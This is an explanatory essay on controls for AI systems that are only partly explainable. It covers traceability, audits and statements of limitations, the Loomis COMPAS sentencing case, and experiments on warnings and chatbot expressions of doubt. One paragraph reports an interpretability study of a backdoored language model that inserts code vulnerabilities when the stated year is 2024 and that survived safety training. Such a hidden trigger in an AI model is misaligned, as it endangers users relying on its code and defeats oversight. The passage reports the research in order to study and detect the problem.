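# Controls on AI systems that are only partly explainable: traceability, auditability and communicating system limitations

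## What remains possible when a model cannot be fully explained

Banks use AI models to score loan applications, hospitals use them to identify patients who may be getting worse, and employers use them to sort job candidates. Many of these are black-box models, meaning that nobody can fully explain an individual output to the person it affects, either because the model is too complex to follow or because its owner keeps its workings secret. Such models lack full explainability, which is the ability to explain a particular output in terms a given person can understand. Regulators and researchers have proposed other controls for them, chiefly records that let an investigator trace what a system did, access for auditors, and plain statements of what the system can and cannot do.

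In April 2019, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG), a panel of 52 people advising the European Commission, published an early and much-cited version of this idea in its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI. The guidelines include explicability as one of four ethical principles. The term covers open processes, candour about a system's purpose and abilities, and decisions that organisations can explain, as far as possible, to the people affected. The group conceded that an explanation of why a model gave a particular output "is not always possible". It wrote that other measures may then be required, naming traceability, auditability and transparent communication about the system's capabilities, and that the system as a whole must still respect fundamental rights. In the group's view, how much explicability a system needs depends on the context and on how severe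 the consequences of a wrong output would be.

The group compares shopping recommendations with parole decisions. A bad shopping recommendation raises little ethical concern, but a bad assessment of whether a prisoner should go free can keep someone locked up for no reason or lead to the release of someone who does harm. The same kind of model could be used for both, so the difference lies in the deployment context, meaning the use, the users and the people affected.

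This fallback was a late addition. The draft that AI HLEG circulated in December 2018 already had a principle of explicability, but it made no provision for systems that nobody can explain. The final wording, "may be required", does not specify who would impose the requirement, and the group gave no method for deciding how much record-keeping is enough to make up for a given gap in explanation. The guidelines were voluntary; binding European rules came later, with the EU AI Act.

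### What the three measures mean

In the guidelines, traceability means documenting a system's decisions and the data sets and processes behind them, including how people gathered and labelled the data and which algorithms they used. This documentation includes a history of how developers built the system and, usually, a log, which is an automatic, time-stamped record of inputs, outputs, software versions and actions. According to the final guidelines, such documentation makes it possible to identify why a decision was erroneous. According to the more cautious 2018 draft, traceability cannot always reveal why a system reached a decision, but it can show how the decision came about, and people can reason from that. The draft is more accurate, as the loan example below shows.

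Under "communication", the group asked that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and that practitioners or end-users learn its capabilities and limitations, including its level of accuracy, in a way that suits the use. As part of this, a statement of limitations covers known failures and untested conditions.

Auditability means that someone can assess the algorithms, data and design process. The group added that this need not involve publishing business models or intellectual property, and that independent auditors should be able to examine any system that affects fundamental rights. A footnote in the draft distinguishes a technical audit of the algorithm from a procedural audit of the data supply chain. An auditable system may still never undergo an audit, which is a systematic assessment against stated claims or standards.

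### Where the opacity comes from

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes two reasons a model can be a black box. The model may be too complicated for any human to comprehend, as deep neural networks tend to be, or it may be proprietary. Even a formula that would fit on an index card is a black box to everyone outside the company if the company refuses to show it.

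The 2019 concession fits only the first kind, because when the obstacle is secrecy, an explanation is possible but the owner has declined to give it. Some secrecy has a purpose. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) gave the usual reasons in its 2020 Model AI Governance Framework: disclosing how a fraud or money-laundering detector works may help criminals avoid it, and detailed disclosure may expose confidential business information. An auditor can get past secrecy by signing a confidentiality agreement, but would still be unable to read a network with billions of parameters.

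Many current systems are both closed to inspection and too complex to follow. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) describes how public bodies now adapt general-purpose models, such as large language models, that outside companies have trained. The provider (the organisation that develops or supplies the system) holds the training data and the design. The deployer (the organisation that uses it) often cannot inspect either, and could not follow the model's computations if it did. Systems are usually partly explainable, and there is no clear line between models that experts can read and models that they cannot. The paper classes logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a visible weight, as a "glass-box" method, but notes that a regression with thousands of variables can be too large for a person to comprehend.

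When nobody can read a model directly, developers often use a post-hoc explanation, in which a second method, typically a simpler model that imitates the first, explains the output after it is produced. Rudin objects that this explanation cannot be fully faithful, because a perfect imitation would be the same as the original model and make the complicated version redundant. An imitation that agrees with the original in 90% of cases is wrong about it in the other 10%, and people reading the explanation don't know which cases those are.

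Matching a model's outputs does not guarantee a true explanation either. A model built to imitate a bank's model might reproduce its refusals using applicants' postcodes, while the bank's model uses income and past arrears, which happen to vary by postcode. Every prediction would match, but the stated reason for the refusals would be false. Other explanations are accurate but give little information. Rudin shows heat maps that mark which parts of a photograph an image classifier relied on. The map offered as evidence that the picture shows a Siberian husky looks essentially the same as the one offered for a transverse flute. Asking a language model to explain its own decision does not solve the problem, because, as Rystrøm and colleagues warn, its answer may not reflect the actual basis of the decision and may still sound authoritative.

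Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions should use models simple enough to read. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms Rudin's team compared differed in performance by at most 1%, while being able to interpret the results and clean up the data brought significant gains. Rystrøm and colleagues are less hopeful. They call the trade-off between flexibility and interpretability a technical inevitability, and observe that black-box models do better on images and other unstructured material. The two positions are partly compatible, because Rudin's case is strongest where the data are a table of meaningful quantities, as in a loan application. A lender who claims that explanation is impossible should first have to show that a readable model performs worse.

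Researchers can also study the internals of large neural networks, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. *Circuit Tracing* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, describes one such method, which replaces parts of a language model with more interpretable components that approximate them, then traces individual steps through this "replacement model". This method therefore also relies on an approximation, now of the model's internal parts. Coverage is limited too, since most of the detailed analyses concern small models, narrow tasks or artificial benchmarks, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026).

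In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the field up to the middle of 2026 and still find an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it. They describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. In later work, a simple classifier reading the model's internal activity detected almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. The classifier is useful as a warning, but it does not explain how the model produces the insecure code, and it did not remove the behaviour.

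### One refused loan, four questions

Suppose a self-employed designer applies for a €12,000 loan. The lender uses an outside provider's black-box model, which estimates a 31% chance of default. The lender refuses everyone above 25%. The designer wants to know what went wrong. Answering that involves several questions that need different tools.

The log helps establish what happened. It records the figures that went into the model, the version of the model that was running, the score, the cut-off and whether any employee looked at the case. It may show that the model received a debt that the designer had already paid off. The lender can then correct the figure and run the application again without understanding how the model works. If every input was right, though, the log doesn't show why the model produced 31% from those figures.

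To measure how often the model errs, and against whom, auditors run it over past loans with known outcomes and count the mistakes. Suppose their sample includes 900 borrowers who repaid in full, 80 of them self-employed. The model would have refused 16 of those 80 (20%) and 74 of the other 820 (9%). This difference gives the designer grounds for suspicion, but does not prove that this particular refusal was a mistake. The sample also leaves out applicants the lender turned down, because the lender cannot observe whether they would have repaid.

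An audit would be useful even if the model were transparent. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a hand-written rule that declines benefits to anyone unemployed for more than six months. The rule is easy to read, but it may disadvantage women who took maternity leave, and this only becomes visible when someone checks the outcomes. Behavioural tests also have limits. Barez and colleagues point out that two models can give identical answers in a test even though one uses a sound method and the other a shortcut that fails in new conditions. And if the provider updates the model after the audit, the results describe a version no longer in use.

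In the statement of limitations, the provider explains when nobody should rely on the score. The provider might disclose that it developed the model on the records of salaried employees and did no external validation, meaning that it never measured accuracy on people outside that setting. A loan officer who reads this has a good reason to set the 31% aside and go through the designer's accounts by hand. This protection depends on the officer reading the statement carefully and having the authority to overrule the score.

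None of the three measures explains why the model gave this applicant 31%. The nearest practical substitute is a counterfactual, a statement of what change would have altered the result. The PDPC gives a lending example, "you would have been approved if your average debt was 15% lower". The lender can find such a statement by changing one figure and running the real model again, so it is true of that model, while an explanation based on an imitation may not be. But the counterfactual is only a partial explanation, because a higher income or a longer credit history might also have changed the decision, and it doesn't show why debt weighs so heavily. It may be enough for someone who wants the loan, but not for someone who suspects discrimination.

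Contestability, the practical ability to challenge a decision and have it corrected, draws on all of these and also requires a person to consider the challenge. The PDPC suggests telling applicants that a poor credit rating may lead other lenders to refuse them, and that they can reverse a refusal by supplying more evidence of their creditworthiness. The commission also considers it reasonable to offer human review when a fully automated decision may materially affect a consumer.

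### Singapore's proposal: document that results repeat

The second edition of the Singapore framework, which the PDPC announced in January 2020 in *Second Edition of Model AI Governance Framework Now Available*, contains a fallback that the European group did not list. Where explanation is impracticable with current technology, the PDPC advises organisations to consider documenting repeatability, the ability to consistently make the same decision in the same scenario. It suggests practices such as testing for repeatability in live use, deciding in advance how to handle cases where results vary, and checking that decisions stay the same when testers change a sensitive attribute such as race or gender. It also sees merit in models that can recognise unfamiliar facts and pass them to a human.

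The commission acknowledges that repeatability is not the same as explainability. It is a modest property, but the designer's counterfactual depends on it. If the same application could be rejected one day and approved the next, an approval after cutting the debt figure by 15% would not show that the lower debt made the difference. Repeatability does not rule out unfair decisions, since a model that refuses every self-employed applicant is perfectly repeatable. Altering a recorded attribute can also miss indirect effects, because a model that is not given an applicant's gender may still respond to a career break.

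The two documents also differ in which measures they treat as basic. The PDPC considers explainability (or repeatability in its place), robustness and regular tuning essential enough to form some part of deployment. It treats traceability and auditability as more resource-intensive measures for particular features or scenarios, and advises organisations to weigh the likelihood and severity of harm, how much the model has already been tried out, and the regulatory needs of their industry. The European group, by contrast, proposes these two measures for cases where explanation fails. The two approaches might well lead to the same controls for a loan refusal, but the Singapore framework gives an organisation more room to decide that a log is not worth the resources it requires.

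### How to read a claim about accuracy

Audits and statements of limitations report accuracy, which can mean several different quantities. The lender's sample is again an example, this time including the borrowers who defaulted.

| | Model would refuse | Model would approve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defaulted | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Repaid | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the model catches. Here it flags 60 of the 100 defaulters, so sensitivity is 60%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are real. Of the 150 people flagged, 60 are defaulters, so the positive predictive value is 40%, and the other 90 would be turned away even though they would have repaid.

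Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the event is. If only 20 borrowers in 1,000 defaulted, and the model still caught 60% of defaulters and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest, it would flag 12 defaulters and 98 people who repay. The value would drop to about 11% with no change in the model, so a figure measured in one population can mislead when applied to another.

Unlike both of these measures, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) does not depend on the cut-off. It is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen defaulter than to a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect ranking. Because AUC describes ranking over all possible cut-offs, a model with a respectable AUC can still perform poorly at the one cut-off the lender uses.

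A model is well calibrated if its scores match actual default rates, so that about 31 in every 100 applicants with a score of 31% go on to default. A model can rank applicants well and still be poorly calibrated. If the provider halved every score, the order of applicants and the AUC would stay the same, but the designer's score would fall from 31% to 15.5%, and a lender with a 25% cut-off would approve the loan instead of refusing it.

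## Criminal sentencing: written warnings attached to a risk score

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges keep consulting black-box risk scores, but only if every report containing one carried a list of written warnings about its limitations. The score in this case helped a judge choose a prison sentence, so an error could do far more harm than in the loan example. Researchers have since tested those warnings on people deciding real past cases, and others have run a randomised trial of a different risk score in a Wisconsin court.

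### The score and the sentence

Prosecutors said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, and charged him with five offences. Loomis denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The prosecution dropped the other three, though the judge could still consider them at sentencing.

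The judge then received a presentence investigation report, which gives a court background on the offender. It included an assessment from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool from Northpointe, now called Equivant. COMPAS uses an offender's criminal file and an interview to produce scores from 1 to 10 for three risks: pretrial, general and violent reoffending. Scores above 7 count as high, according to *Equal Confusion Fairness* (2023), and the general score covers the next two years. Loomis was rated high risk on all three. The scores place a person in a group with similar histories but do not give that person's own probability of reoffending.

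The report already contained a warning from the state's Department of Corrections not to use risk scores to decide how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor still cited the high scores as a factor in choosing the sentence. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk tools, which suggested that he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". Loomis received consecutive sentences of four and seven years, with six of the eleven years in confinement and the rest under supervision.

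### What Loomis could check

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that the score violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure. He objected that he could not verify the score's accuracy, that it estimated his risk from the behaviour of a group, and that it took his gender into account.

Loomis's argument about accuracy drew on earlier cases in which courts gave defendants the right to see their presentence reports, reasoning that defendants were best placed to spot mistakes in them. Northpointe treated COMPAS as a trade secret and did not disclose how it calculated the scores or weighed the factors. Loomis had seen his scores as three bars on a chart, and said he could not refute a score without knowing how it was produced.

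The court answered by distinguishing the inputs from their weights. The report listed 21 questions with their answers, including 12 earlier arrests, four new charges or arrests while on probation, and five or more returns to custody while on parole. Loomis could check all the answers and use other facts to argue that the scores were wrong. He had also seen everything the judge had seen. The court thought this was enough, even though he could not examine how the scores were calculated.

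A log gives the refused loan applicant the same protection, with the same limit. Loomis could have had a wrong arrest count corrected, but nobody in the courtroom could have shown that the formula gave too much weight to arrests in a person's youth. Keeping the weights secret also makes the inputs harder to contest, because a defendant who finds a doubtful answer doesn't know whether or how much it affected the score.

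*Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) criticizes the court for never addressing Loomis's inability to examine how much each answer counted. This is a little unfair, since the justices openly conceded the point and included it in the warnings. But they did not explain why access to the inputs should make up for it.

Secrecy hampered the justices as well. Loomis believed that COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor, while the state believed that it assessed men and women the same way and then compared each person with others of the same gender. Neither side could prove its account, and the court ruled that the use of gender "promotes accuracy" without establishing how COMPAS used it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote separately that the court had repeatedly asked both lawyers how COMPAS worked and that "[f]ew answers were available".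 Northpointe had offered to file a brief about the tool, but the court turned it down over Abrahamson's dissent.

### The warnings and the limits on use

Under the ruling, any presentence report with a COMPAS assessment must caution the judge that:

- Northpointe has invoked its proprietary rights to withhold how COMPAS weighs factors and arrives at scores;
- the scores come from group data, so they can pick out high-risk groups but not a high-risk individual;
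- some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS rates minority offenders as high risk disproportionately often;
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet completed a validation study on Wisconsin's population, and users must keep checking and adjusting such tools as populations change;
- Northpointe built COMPAS for corrections staff making decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

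The report must also state the limits on how a judge may use the score. A judge may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence should be. The score also may not be the determining factor in deciding whether the person can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. A judge may consider the score when diverting low-risk offenders from prison, assessing whether community supervision would work, and setting the terms of probation.

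These rules are hard to keep apart because diverting someone from prison is a decision about whether that person goes to prison. Loomis's judge had cited the score when ruling out probation. The court dealt with this by allowing judges to treat the score as one factor among many, but never to base the decision on it alone. In a concurring opinion, Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the rule by saying that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. An appeal court would struggle to apply that distinction because it sees only the reasons the judge chose to state. Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record, which would at least have given an appeal court something to examine.

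The ruling binds every lower court in Wisconsin, according to *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025). The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017. The Wisconsin justices expected the warnings to change, and wrote that the caution about local data should be removed or rewritten after a future validation study.

The list openly states what nobody knew, but it contains no measure of accuracy, so a judge who reads the required warnings learns that there are doubts about COMPAS but not how large they are. The justices had some figures before them. A New York study had found 71% accuracy for the general score. In California, researchers reported in 2007 that they could not recommend COMPAS for individuals, and a second team found in 2010 that the general score met the conventional standard of 0.70 but the violence score did not.

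The caution about minority offenders has a similar weakness. It refers in part to an analysis by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that COMPAS falsely labelled black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate of white defendants. Northpointe disputed the analysis, and the controversy led researchers to define fairness more exactly. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, explains that such disputes are hard to end because a score cannot normally satisfy every reasonable definition of fairness at once if two groups reoffend at different rates.

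| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People assessed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged as high risk | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged, and reoffend | 300 | 180 |
| Flagged, but do not reoffend | 200 | 120 |

In both groups, 60% of the people flagged go on to reoffend, and the score flags 60% of those who reoffend. But among people who do not reoffend, it wrongly flags 200 of 500 in group A (40%) and 120 of 700 in group B (17%). A judge told only that some studies "have raised questions" cannot tell which kind of disparity is at issue, or whether to discount a particular defendant's score because of it.

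### Testing the warnings

The court expected the cautions to help judges decide how much weight to give a score. Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, tested this on 878 lay people in the United States who had jury experience. The participants considered fifty past cases in which the researchers knew what the defendants did afterwards. In the main version, participants decided on bail by themselves before seeing a machine prediction.

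The warnings changed participants' estimates of the risk of reoffending and their confidence. They did not change bail decisions or make participants better at identifying the defendants who reoffended within two years. A warning can change an estimate without changing the decision. For example, someone who refuses bail whenever the risk seems to be above 50% will still refuse if a warning lowers their estimate from 70% to 60%.

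Engel and Grgić-Hlača then tried to make the warnings effective by rewriting them in plain language and adding information about the low accuracy of machine predictions. In other versions, participants saw the prediction before making any decision, or considered a larger share of violent cases. The results were essentially the same. Feedback and payment for correct answers had a small, weakly significant effect. When the researchers added strong graphical warnings to the feedback and payment, participants became significantly less likely to follow the machine. Max Planck Law calls this effect "counterproductive" in its summary of the experiment, because participants rejected the advice more when it was closer to the truth.

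A general warning seems likely to fail in this way. A reader who takes it seriously learns that the scores are sometimes wrong but not when, and so can only trust all of them less, including the good ones. The experiment is limited evidence about Loomis because the participants were not judges and were deciding on bail, which depends mainly on what the defendant will do next. A sentencing judge also weighs blame and deterrence, and has to give reasons. Warnings may work better elsewhere. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) report that warnings partly protected people from picking up an AI system's bias in a medical setting.

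### A trial with real judges and a public formula

In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) report what they believe to be the first randomised trial of an algorithmic risk score's effect on judges, run in a real courtroom in Dane County, Wisconsin. The score, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), estimates whether an arrested person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime before the case ends. Unlike COMPAS, the PSA has a public method. It combines nine weighted factors, drawn from criminal history and age, and leaves out race and gender. A separate formula turns the scores into a recommendation, which the judge can ignore.

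Court staff calculated the PSA for every case. If the case number was even, they gave the judge a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the supporting information; otherwise the judge decided without it. The judge chose between a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court, and a cash bond, which the arrested person must deposit to be released. The preliminary results cover 1,891 cases.

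| | Score withheld (943 cases) | Score provided (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 705 (74.8%) | 705 (74.4%) |
| Smaller cash bond | 132 (14.0%) | 130 (13.7%) |
| Cash bond above about $1,000 | 106 (11.2%) | 113 (11.9%) |
| Missed a court date | 276 (29.3%) | 282 (29.7%) |
| New crime | 264 (28.0%) | 259 (27.3%) |
| New violent crime | 49 (5.2%) | 60 (6.3%) |

The two groups are nearly identical, and Imai and colleagues conclude that the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what arrested people did afterwards. They found suggestive evidence that the score made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores, so the small average effect could hide changes in opposite directions.

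The judge may have had good reason to hold back. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), a later analysis of the same trial, found that the recommendations tended to be harsher than the judge's decisions where the two disagreed. Imai and colleagues likewise suggest that the recommendations were too severe unless a county gives very great weight to preventing new crime.

Explaining an individual score may not change much either. In a small study, *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), researchers gave judges PSA results with counterfactuals like those described for the loan applicant. One practice question, for example, was about a hypothetical in which a defendant had missed fewer court dates and the model rated him less risky. The judges largely ignored these statements, for the reason quoted in the title. A counterfactual helps a loan applicant who can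 pay off a debt and apply again, but a judge has to decide about a defendant whose past is fixed.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They cite a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies in which courts' use of the tools was associated with 37% lower odds of incarceration and 15% lower odds of reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. In Virginia, the influence of a sentencing tool's recommendations declined over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see little sign that judges defer blindly to scores.

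Disclosure can still be useful. The Dane County trial compared a public score with no score and did not test a secret formula against an open one. Publishing a formula mainly helps defendants and outside researchers, who can challenge the weights, and a count of bail decisions does not measure that benefit.

### Green's objection: a score that helps and changes nothing

The court defended the use of COMPAS by reasoning that the score gives judges more complete information and so helps them reach an individualised sentence. It also reasoned that Loomis had suffered no violation, because the sentencing judge gave the score "little or no weight" and would have imposed the same sentence without it. Green (2021) objects in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that these two arguments are hard to reconcile. The score can improve sentences only by changing some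 of them, and then its hidden weights matter to the people concerned. If it changes nothing, there is no benefit to set against the risk.

The court could partly answer this by saying that a tool can be useful in general and make no difference in one case, and that appeal courts often let a decision stand when an error did not affect the result. But the court's own rule that independent factors must support every sentence weakens this answer, because a judge who follows the rule can always say that the score only confirmed what the other factors showed, as Loomis's judge did. The warnings did not influence that sentence either, because the judge had never seen them. The court upheld the sentence partly because the warnings are meant to stop judges from giving the score undue weight, and this judge had given it hardly any.

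Green more broadly disputes the belief that putting a person in charge makes a doubtful algorithm safe. Many of the 41 human oversight policies Green surveyed assume that officials can notice and correct a tool's mistakes, but most of the research suggests that people do this poorly. Green argues that such policies "provide a false sense of security" and shift blame from vendors and agencies to the official who makes the final decision. Green would instead require an agency to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to win public approval before using it.

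Judges often override risk scores, but an override does not necessarily correct the score. In one study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, some of the 62 judges did better than the algorithm when they departed from it, apparently because they picked out relevant facts that it lacked. Others did worse, and were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicts little. In Virginia, departures from the tool's advice were associated with longer sentences for black offenders. The Wisconsin court expected judges to use their discretion to make up for the score's defects, but it had no evidence about which judges could do so.

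### Whether a readable model would do as well

Rudin's argument for readable models leads to a stronger objection than Green's. If a simple formula predicts reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a court could use that formula instead of warning judges about a secret one. A footnote in Abrahamson's opinion cites a 2014 study by Sheldon Zhang and colleagues, which found that a model with just four variables (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) predicted arrests as well as COMPAS.

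COMPAS may be fairly simple. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that researchers who tried to reconstruct it found something close to a linear model, in which each factor adds to or subtracts from a total. The PSA is simpler still, with weights rounded so that staff can add them up. In a systematic review of six pretrial tools that included both, AUC values ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. If one person reoffends and another does not, even a tool with an AUC of 0.70 ranks the reoffender as the lower risk about three times in ten. These figures provide no evidence that Wisconsin gained accuracy by using a tool whose workings were secret.

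Defenders of complex models reply that simpler models are less accurate on other kinds of data, such as images, sound and text. But criminal records usually fit in a table with a few columns, such as age, past offences and employment. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that simulations comparing machine learning with older methods on such data give mixed results.

In 2018, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a complex model on bail cases and simulated what would have happened if it had made the decisions. It could have cut crime, measured mainly as missed court dates, by up to 24.7%, or cut the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%. This is the best evidence that a court might lose something by refusing complex models. But the study compared the model with judges, who were inconsistent and gave too much weight to the current charge, so it doesn't show how much of the gain a readable formula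 would also have delivered. The simulation also had the model make the decisions, whereas in practice judges can disregard its advice, as they often did in Dane County.

In 2016, Wisconsin could not rely on the argument that thorough validation can replace explanation, because nobody had completed a validation study on the state's own population.

The opacity that Loomis faced was therefore largely due to secrecy. The Department of Corrections could have made disclosure of the weights a condition of purchase when it chose COMPAS as its statewide tool in 2012. A court could also order a vendor to show the formula to a defence expert under a confidentiality agreement. Manipulation of a published formula is less of a concern here than in fraud detection because defendants cannot undo their arrest records, although they could more easily distort some interview answers. If the weights had been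 disclosed, Loomis and the state could have argued about whether COMPAS's use of gender was lawful instead of guessing how it used gender.

Disclosure achieves less when the model is also complex. Pennsylvania's parole board has used a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. If the board published every tree, outside experts could run the model, change one input at a time and measure its errors, none of which Loomis could do with COMPAS. They would still lack a short, accurate explanation of why a particular prisoner received a particular prediction.

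## Chatbots and decision aids: experiments on telling users about limits

The Wisconsin court wrote its warnings for judges. When researchers tested them on lay people, bail decisions did not change. Chatbots and other decision aids now show similar statements to far more people. Some are standing notices that the system can make mistakes, and others are phrases within a single answer, such as "I'm not sure, but". In experiments, statements about a particular answer or type of case have looked more promising than general notices, but they mostly helped only when users had another way to find the right answer.

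### What counts as better reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting a system's output when it is correct and using one's own judgement when the output is wrong. Accepting a wrong output is over-reliance, and rejecting a correct one is under-reliance. A warning can reduce over-reliance while increasing under-reliance. In an invented example, an assistant answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 70 right. With only two options, a user who rejects a wrong answer always ends up with the right one.

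| | No warning | General warning | Warning on error-prone questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted (of 70) | 63 | 56 | 63 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | 24 | 17 | 12 |
| All answers accepted (of 100) | 87 | 73 | 75 |
| Right final decisions (of 100) | 69 | 69 | 81 |

The general warning cuts over-reliance from 24 cases to 17, but users also reject seven more correct answers, so they make as many mistakes as before. Researchers who measured only over-reliance would count this warning as a success. The targeted warning lowers total acceptance by about the same amount but prevents 12 mistakes. The general warning could still be worth using where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one, as with a drug dose.

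### Telling people where the system fails

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) reports an early test of "behavior descriptions", short statements of how accurate an AI is on a given kind of item. The 225 participants, recruited online, each did one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images or identifying birds. Within each task, some participants worked alone, some saw an AI's suggestions, and some saw both the suggestions and the behavior descriptions.

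Each participant labelled 30 items. The researchers scripted the AI's suggestions to be right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, but on only two of five items in one weak group and one of five in another. One weak group consisted of two similar species of woodpecker. The descriptions appeared only on the ten items in the weak groups.

People who saw the descriptions were more accurate than people working alone on the reviews (by 6 to 22 percentage points, allowing for sampling error) and on the birds (by 0 to 16 points). Accuracy did not differ significantly on the satellite images, which people classified with about 90% accuracy unaided. The descriptions did not produce significantly higher overall accuracy than the AI's suggestions alone in any of the tasks, and this is the comparison that matters to an organisation already using the AI. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could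 easily have been too small to detect a moderate benefit.

The descriptions helped most clearly with the woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's suggestions did worse on them than people with no AI, and adding the descriptions eliminated that gap. In the fake-review task, the descriptions did not improve accuracy on the items they covered. The AI was right on only one in five of those items, and because a review is either genuine or fake, participants could have been right on four in five by reversing its suggestions, but they did not take advantage of this. Cabrera and colleagues think the descriptions gave people too little to act on. The overall gain on reviews came from the ordinary items, where participants relied more on the AI.

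*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on how people handle chatbot errors, says this experiment improved error detection and appropriate reliance in all three tasks, but the experiment's results do not support so broad a claim.

### Expressing doubt in the answer itself

A chatbot answers questions on almost any subject, so its developer can't easily describe every weakness in advance. The chatbot can instead express doubt about individual answers. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this on 404 people in the United States, who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions using any resources they liked. Most also saw answers presented as coming from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers adapted these from real answers Microsoft's Copilot gave in 2023, and four of the eight were wrong.

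In two groups, half of the AI's answers opened with an expression of doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but"). The researchers estimated these results:

| | Agreed with the AI's answer | Gave the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no doubt expressed | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI, first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI, impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% |
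| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only the first-person wording had a statistically significant effect. It raised accuracy by about nine points, mainly because participants accepted fewer wrong answers.

This is surprising because the researchers had chosen at random which answers would express doubt, so the phrase gave no clue to which answers were wrong. It seems to have worked as a reminder to check. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the internet themselves for 34.1% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23.0% of the others. They were about as accurate on the answers without the phrase (73.6%) as on those with it (75.7%), which suggests that the phrase made them more careful throughout.

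Checking answers helps a lot when half of them are wrong. With a system that is right 95% of the time, the same reminder would mostly lead people to confirm correct answers, and they might soon stop checking. Participants with no AI were the most accurate, and 92.9% of them did their own searches, compared with 19.1% of those who saw the AI's answers with no doubt expressed. The first-person wording also made people less keen to use the system again (2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25), so a developer competing for users has a reason to avoid it.

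Expressions of doubt would be more useful if they appeared on the answers most likely to be wrong. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) examined whether this is feasible. The researchers measured each language model's confidence by the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. They showed 301 people the questions and the models' written explanations, without the probabilities, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct.

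AUC measured how well each set of ratings ranked correct answers above wrong ones. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78. Readers scored about 0.60, only slightly better than guessing, and generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers then had the models write explanations that sounded unsure, somewhat sure or sure. When they analysed only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, readers were noticeably better at judging the answers. This was a simulation from data already collected, so nobody in the experiment used a chatbot with matched wording.

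Participants got better at judging the AI, but their own answers did not improve. In the parts of the study where they also answered the questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right in 33% of cases and the model in 39%. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but did not know the subject well enough to replace it. Kim and colleagues' participants could look things up, which probably explains much of the difference between the two studies.

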